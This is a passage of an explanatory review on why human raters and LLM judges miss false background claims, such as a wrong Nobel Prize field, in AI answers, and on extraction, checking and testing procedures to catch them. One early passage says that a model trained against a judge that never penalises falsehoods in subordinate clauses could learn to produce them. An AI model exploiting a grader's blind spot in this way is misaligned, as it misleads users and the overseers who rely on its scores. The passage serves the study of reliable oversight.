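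Agreement within a panel of LLM judges is still weak evidence that its verdicts are right, so *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared the verdicts of its four LLM judges with those of clinicians.

### Consistent and wrong

Developers often check whether a judge gives the same verdicts when run again. Norman and colleagues did this for 21 judges, and also showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. A fair judge should choose each position about half the time. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability but favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position 62.5% of the time.

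Norman and colleagues did not test background claims, but the same problem would apply to them. A judge that overlooked every false remark in a subordinate clause would look reliable because it would give identical verdicts on every run. It would also be worse for training than a judge that missed the same number of errors at random. Random misses lower the average penalty for a falsehood, but this judge would never penalize falsehoods in subordinate clauses, so the model could learn to produce them.

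### Checking one claim at a time

LLM judges do much better when given the exact claim to look for. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim appeared in the answer. Where a claim was missing, Zhu often included a sentence on the same topic that asserted something else, so the judge could not succeed by matching topics.

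Haiku produced usable verdicts for 180 answers and got only 4.72% of the checklist items wrong. The same model missed 14 of Kwon's 20 misleading memories. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the broad question was part of the reason Haiku missed so many memories.

Nearly all of Haiku's errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and error-free ones, so it would not have revealed this leniency. Comparing the verdicts with known answers did reveal it, and also showed that 5 of the 130 checklist items, which a developer could rewrite, accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

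Zhu's checklists contain claims that a good answer should include, so they don't cover a false remark about Curie's second prize. Someone writing a checklist for the question about her notebooks would have no reason to anticipate that remark. To get the same accuracy on background claims, a developer would first have to extract those claims from the answer.

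## Grading procedures that make background claims visible

People check the part of an answer that responds to the question more reliably than the rest. A grading procedure could exploit this by turning every background claim into a question of its own:

1. List every claim in the answer, including the ones it presupposes.
2. Rewrite each claim as a plain assertion that makes sense by itself.
3. Check each assertion against a source.
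4. Quote the words in the source that justify each verdict.
5. Score the whole answer, but only after finishing the list.

For the sentence "Marie Curie's notebooks from before her second Nobel Prize in physics are still radioactive", the list would look like this:

| Rewritten claim | Verdict | What the quotation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie kept notebooks. | Supported | That she kept them |
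| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics. | Contradicted | That her second prize was in chemistry |
| Marie Curie's notebooks are still radioactive. | Supported | That they are radioactive today |

A grader using this table doesn't have to spot the claim about the prize, because it is listed on its own line. The main point still stands, and the grader can then decide how much to lower the score for the false claim.

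None of the studies described here tests the full procedure on background claims in AI answers. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, and their results suggest two main ways the procedure could fail. The list may leave out the presupposed claim, or the check may reject too many true claims.

### Do claim extractors keep presuppositions?

Software already does a version of the first two steps. FActScore, a method from 2023, split AI-written biographies into short facts and checked each one separately. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors, including SAFE, which searches the web for evidence on each fact, and VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims.

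These tools differ widely in what they count as a claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the extractor. In *MedScore* (2025), VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of 300 medical answers. FActScore had the opposite problem, and annotators judged 81% of the claims it extracted from three answers faulty.

The most careful comparison of extractors is in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), which introduced an extractor called Claimify. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on answers by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, then used a language model to judge whether each extracted claim followed from the text and what share of the checkable details the claims covered.

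| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |

DnD covered the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. VeriScore rarely added anything, but it missed nearly half of the details. A developer who wants to catch false background claims should probably accept some extra claims, because later steps can discard them but cannot recover claims the extractor missed.

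The comparison has no separate score for presuppositions. A language model wrote the list of details, so an extractor would lose no marks for dropping a presupposition that the model had also overlooked. One of the paper's examples is encouraging, though. The sentence says that a podcaster's views "clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations", and the extracted claim is that John Smith supports government regulations. The sentence presupposes this with a possessive phrase, like "her second Nobel Prize in physics".

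Some extraction instructions could hide background claims. The prompt in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes the rule "Do not infer unstated information." *FactReasoner* (2025) likewise forbids any information beyond what the paragraph explicitly states. These rules stop a model from inventing claims, but a model following them could also leave out the claim that Curie won a second physics prize, because the notebook sentence never states it. A simple experiment would be to remove the rule and count the presuppositions that the extractor recovers.

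The closest evidence comes from two studies of software. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) tested whether models could list the implicit assumptions in AI-generated code, using a key of 676 assumptions from 180 tasks. Three open models recovered between 47% and 75% of them. GPT-4o recovered 91%, but it had also written the key. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) found that 17 of 18 model configurations recovered a smaller share of implicit premises than of stated ones. Two methods that used no language model to reason about the text found about half of the stated premises but only 2 of the 16 implicit ones.

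Presuppositions may be easier to recover than these assumptions, because a word such as "second" or "stopped" signals them. But the software results are a good reason not to assume that an extractor finds background claims as often as it finds main points.

People also find this step difficult. *Pregnant Questions* (2023), a study of questions about maternal health, reports that linguists' frameworks for assumptions are hard for non-linguists to use. Its annotators therefore first listed the smaller questions a full answer would have to address, then wrote down what the patient might believe. Human graders could use a similar prompt, such as "What would have to be true for this sentence to make sense?"

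### Rewriting without burying the claim again

If an extractor copies the notebook sentence onto its list unchanged, the false prize is still in the background. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, give a good example of the problem. They turned the question "When did they stop using lead in pencils?" into the statement "People stopped using lead in pencils." That is a plain assertion, but "stopped" still presupposes that pencils once contained lead, which is false. (The "lead" is graphite.) Their method therefore goes further and lists three assumptions:

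- Pencils were once made using lead.
- Pencils no longer contain lead.
- There was a specific time when people stopped using lead in pencils.

Wang and Blanco found that models usually judged the original question more accurately than the single statement it was converted into. They attribute this to assumptions lost in the conversion.

The rewriting can also correct the error by accident. A model that has learned about the chemistry prize might write "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize", which is true, and the mistake would disappear before anyone checked it. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that altered claims can be true and still misrepresent the original. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has its extractor copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong. But a presupposition needs some rephrasing to become an assertion. A better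 rule might let the extractor change the grammar but require it to keep every name, number, date and field.

Extractors can also make the opposite mistake of adding information. *TriQua* (2026) compares several extractors, and a manual inspection suggested that one sometimes added context that was not in the source text. If the added information is false, the answer loses marks for an error it doesn't contain.

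Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, tested whether removing presuppositions helps a model verify claims. Their example is the claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928. A model might turn this into the question "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which presupposes that one did. Their method first asks whether there was an Oscar in 1928 (the first ceremony was in 1929) and only then whether a Bollywood film won it.

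Roy Dipta and Ferraro report gains of 2 to 5 percentage points from presupposition-free questions, compared with a model that verifies claims without them, but most of the gain seems to come from breaking the claim into questions. Across the nine combinations of dataset and prompt in their main results, ordinary questions raised accuracy by an average of about 3 points. Removing the presuppositions added only another quarter of a point, and accuracy fell in two of the nine. This is weak support for the extra step, though the benefit may be larger for claims with a false presupposition if the datasets contained few of them. They also did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

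### Checking each claim

Some evidence supports checking claims one at a time. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 small models the same factual questions separately and in groups of five. Almost all the models did better on separate questions. In the groups, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth, although the later questions may also have been harder. The models were answering questions, not grading, so the result supports separate checks only indirectly.

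This way of checking presuppositions comes from research on users' questions. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, a 2021 paper by Najoung Kim and colleagues, proposed generating a question's presuppositions, verifying them and explaining any that fail. Unverifiable presuppositions accounted for about 21% of the unanswerable questions in a widely used dataset.

Wang and Blanco's method is a recent version of this. GPT-4o listed an average of 4.7 assumptions per question, and a model then judged each one, with or without sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. If the model judged any assumption false, the question counted as faulty. Nearly all the listed assumptions were genuine. Wang and Blanco could not measure how many were missing, because nobody can say what a complete list would contain.

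Listing the assumptions helped a weaker model more than a stronger one. With retrieved evidence in both cases, Llama 3 70B scored 2 to 8 points higher on three sets of questions when it listed the assumptions than when it judged each question as a whole. GPT-4o gained about 2 points on one set, lost nearly 3 on another and barely changed on the third. The method identified the false assumption well, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.88, but Wang and Blanco measured this only on questions it had already correctly classified as faulty.

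False alarms are the bigger problem. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) gave models presuppositions that people had already identified and asked them only to judge whether each was true. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash with web search.

| Presuppositions from | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
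| Questions about cancer | 96% | 31% |
| Simple factual questions | 94% | 76% |

The smaller models accepted fewer than half of the true presuppositions in every setting. Extra reasoning did not fix this, and it reduced Gemini's acceptance of true cancer presuppositions to 21%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't prove.

Suppose an answer contains ten background claims, one of them false. At Gemini's rates for cancer questions, a grader would flag the false claim almost every time but would also flag about six of the nine true ones. At Gemini's rates for simple factual questions, it would flag about two of the true ones.

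False presuppositions are also much less common in ordinary use than in most tests. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13% of 100 real chatbot questions. When they weighted their results by that rate, answering the question directly scored better than any method designed to catch false presuppositions.

One remedy is for graders to separate claims that a source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. A biography that gives chemistry as the field of Curie's 1911 prize contradicts the notebook answer, so the grader can reject the claim with confidence. This works less well for invented things. If an answer refers to "the 2019 recall of the drug" and there was no recall, a search may find nothing, and that absence is the only clue. Claims that the source doesn't mention therefore need a second check, ideally by a person, before the grader deducts marks for them.

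### Quotations and the final score

Requiring graders to quote the source lets the next reader check their verdicts, and a program can confirm that the quoted words appear there. Kwon's FACTWASH discards verdicts that quote words the source doesn't contain, though its detector still found only 8 of 27 unsupported additions.

A genuine quotation can be irrelevant, too. For the question "How to open the door in the house?", Wang and Blanco's system retrieved a sentence about open-house events held by landlords. Irrelevant evidence caused about a quarter of the errors they examined. The quotation should therefore address the specific claim. A passage about Curie's life that never names the field of her second prize would not be enough. None of these studies compares the same grader with and without a quotation requirement, so its benefit is a plausible guess.

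How the grader combines the verdicts matters as much as how it reaches them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* introduced FactForm, a grader in which a language model fills in a fixed form and a program turns the form into a score. If an answer matches the reference answer, FactForm accepts it. Otherwise, it uses a note of facts from Wikipedia, which it retrieves using only the question so that the answer can't influence the evidence.

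On new answers, FactForm's balanced error (the average of its errors on right and wrong answers) was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. The improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. FactForm accepted more wrong answers than the strictest LLM judge in the comparison, with an error of 0.073 against 0.027.

The form has a field for a "material error", which cuts most of the score to a quarter, but only a false statement about exactly what the user asked qualifies. The false claim about the prize in the notebook answer would not count. The answer would match the reference and receive 0.9 points, plus up to 0.1 depending on the model's estimate of whether a careful fact-checker would accept it. The false claim could lower the score by at most 0.1. If it counted as a material error, the score would be no higher than about 0.33.

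The retrieval rule has the same limitation. Evidence that FactForm looks up for a question about Curie's notebooks is unlikely to mention the field of her second prize. A grader could still check the main point against independent evidence and run a separate search for each background claim on the list.

### Critiques for human raters

A model can also help a human rater by pointing out possible errors. OpenAI tried this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, then compared critiques by language models with critiques by other contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example.

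The models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had labelled "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. But the models sometimes reported nonexistent bugs or flagged trivial problems, and they did this more often in longer critiques. Contractors who worked with a model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

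Contractors often deleted the model's comments but seldom added their own. This suggests that people working with the model mainly remove its false alarms, and would probably not catch a background error that it misses. The experiments used code, and finding a bug is a different task from noticing a false claim about a Nobel Prize in a subordinate clause.

How well an AI assistant helps raters partly depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that follows much of the procedure above. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, gives its reasoning and rates each claim. They tested ten versions that showed raters different parts of this output. Raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, showing only the search results and quotations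 helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

The best arrangement used the AI's ratings where it was confident and otherwise used ratings from people who had this evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no assistance. But as raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more directive kinds of assistance made them worse. A sensible procedure would show raters the list of claims and the quotations, but hide the model's verdicts until they have recorded their own.

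### Warnings, print and pay

Simpler remedies have less support. In the Moses experiments, people who had been warned still missed about half the errors, harder print also reduced correct answers, and more pay mostly made people more cautious. A warning doubled the detection of Baker's error about Reagan, but only to 51%, and it doesn't show readers where to look.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave four groups of American adults different briefings and a fifth group none, then asked all 749 participants to rate how believable 20 claims were. Here too, a general reminder to think about accuracy did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones.

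The fullest briefing taught people common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear, and reminded them that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. On a seven-point scale, it widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics but only 0.04 on familiar ones. The overall gain was not statistically significant. Belief in true claims did not change, which is an advantage over methods that make people more suspicious of true and false claims alike.

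This briefing would probably do little to help raters catch background errors. Participants saw each claim directly, so they never had to find it in the background of a longer answer. The phrase "her second Nobel Prize in physics" doesn't appeal to fear or authority, so a rater trained to look for persuasion would find none in it.

### What a second grader adds

Baker and Wagner's students caught 69% of false facts in subordinate clauses. At that rate, if an answer contains three such errors, a grader has about a 33% chance (0.69³) of catching them all. A second grader can help a lot, but only by catching errors the first one missed. The table counts a claim as flagged if either grader objects to it.

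| | One error caught | All three errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 69% | 33% |
| Two graders whose misses are independent | 90% | 74% |
| Two graders who miss the same errors | 69% | 33% |

Two independent graders who each miss 31% of errors would both miss a given error about 10% of the time (0.31²). If they miss the same errors, the figure stays at 31% and the second grader catches nothing the first didn't.

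Real graders share some of their errors. If five of Jain and colleagues' raters, each right 75.1% of the time, made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Much of the expected benefit was missing because many raters misjudged the same sentences.

AssumptionMiner shows a similar shortfall in models. Two open models recovered 75% and 73% of the assumptions separately, and 82% together. If their misses had been independent, combining everything either model found would have recovered 93%. However, the study weighted entries by confidence, which may have discarded some correct ones.

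LLM judges often share errors, so a second copy of the same judge is a poor choice. Giving the second grader a different task may help more. One grader could judge whether the answer is helpful, and the other could see only the list of rewritten claims, without the question or the fluent prose around them, so that the answer's main point wouldn't distract it. But both would still miss a claim that the extractor left out, so running two different extractors may be better than having two graders check the same list.

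Extra graders also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, two independent graders would together reject nearly 10%.

### Planting errors to test a procedure

A developer can test whether a grading procedure works by planting errors in answers, much as McAleese and colleagues did with code. The developer takes accurate answers and makes three versions of each, with the same falsehood asserted, mentioned in passing or presupposed. Matching versions would give the true fact in the same three forms, for example by referring to Curie's second Nobel Prize as a chemistry prize.

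Each human grader should see only one version of a given falsehood, since seeing it stated openly would alert them to it in the other versions. Different graders should see different versions, so that every falsehood appears equally often in each form. A plain statement is longer than a phrase, but the answers should otherwise be as similar as possible in length and in where the falsehood appears. The test should also use many different facts and several triggers, because results for one famous scientist and one possessive phrase might not generalise.

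The test also needs to vary the user's question. Half the graders could see the answer after a question about Curie's notebooks, and the other half could see the same answer after a question about her prizes. Otherwise, a developer could not tell whether graders missed the claim because of its grammar or because the question wasn't about it.

Graders would first score the answer as usual, then mark any errors they had noticed, and finally take the knowledge check. The marks would distinguish errors the grader overlooked from errors the grader forgave. Asking graders to mark errors would change how they read the next answer, so a developer interested in normal grading should collect all the scores before mentioning errors. Graders may then need to see the answers again.

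This gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each form. Detecting a gap like Baker and Wagner's would again take at least 250 judgements of each form. A procedure succeeds if it raises detection of presupposed falsehoods without similarly raising objections to the matching true claims.

Recording whether the extractor or the checker missed each planted error also shows which one to improve. Suppose the extractor recovers two-thirds of the presupposed claims, about what one of the better models achieved with implicit premises in the software-design study, and the checker rejects 95% of the false claims it receives. The procedure would catch only 63% of the errors, fewer than Baker and Wagner's students caught in subordinate clauses just by reading. Even a perfect checker would raise this only to 67%, so the developer should work on the extractor.

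McAleese and colleagues' method should be changed to include background errors that models have made unprompted as well as planted ones. They asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. This makes the test demanding, but the resulting miss rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary errors are missed, and they are biased against the model used for the selection. Planted errors are still needed because a collection of natural errors that raters reported would leave out the ones they overlooked.

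### Cost and trivial errors

Checking every claim by hand is slow. In Jain and colleagues' first round, workers rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, rating a biography with 20 to 33 claims would take 48 to 79 minutes, though workers might rate short rewritten claims faster than full sentences. Few developers could check the thousands of answers they use in training this way.

Models are much cheaper. Wang and Blanco's method needed about five extra queries per question, but still used fewer tokens than o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ElementCheck also describes two faster extractors. VeriFastScore extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact runs fewer searches by settling some claims in advance when the model is confident. This is risky for background errors, because a model might confidently accept a nearly correct claim, such as a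 second physics prize.

A developer could use the cheap version on most answers and have people check a random sample in full. If people checked only the claims that a model flagged, they would remove its false alarms but never find the falsehoods it missed.

The list also needs a stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that one can keep splitting a claim about a plastic bag ban in California until one reaches "California exists". Every answer presupposes many facts like this, and checking them wastes effort and creates more chances for false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, it has a 40% chance of rejecting at least one claim in an entirely accurate answer with ten claims, and a 79% chance with thirty. An extractor could leave out facts that no reasonable reader would doubt, but it may then also leave out a falsehood such as "Marie Curie won a second Nobel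 Prize in physics". A safer rule is to leave out only bare statements that familiar things exist, and to keep anything with a specific date, number, event, source or award.

Even a real error may be too minor to fail an answer. The wrong prize hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the notebooks are radioactive, but a student writing a biography could copy it. The grader should therefore record whether a claim is false separately from how much it matters. A small deduction would penalize the model for the error without scoring the answer as low as one that got the notebooks wrong.
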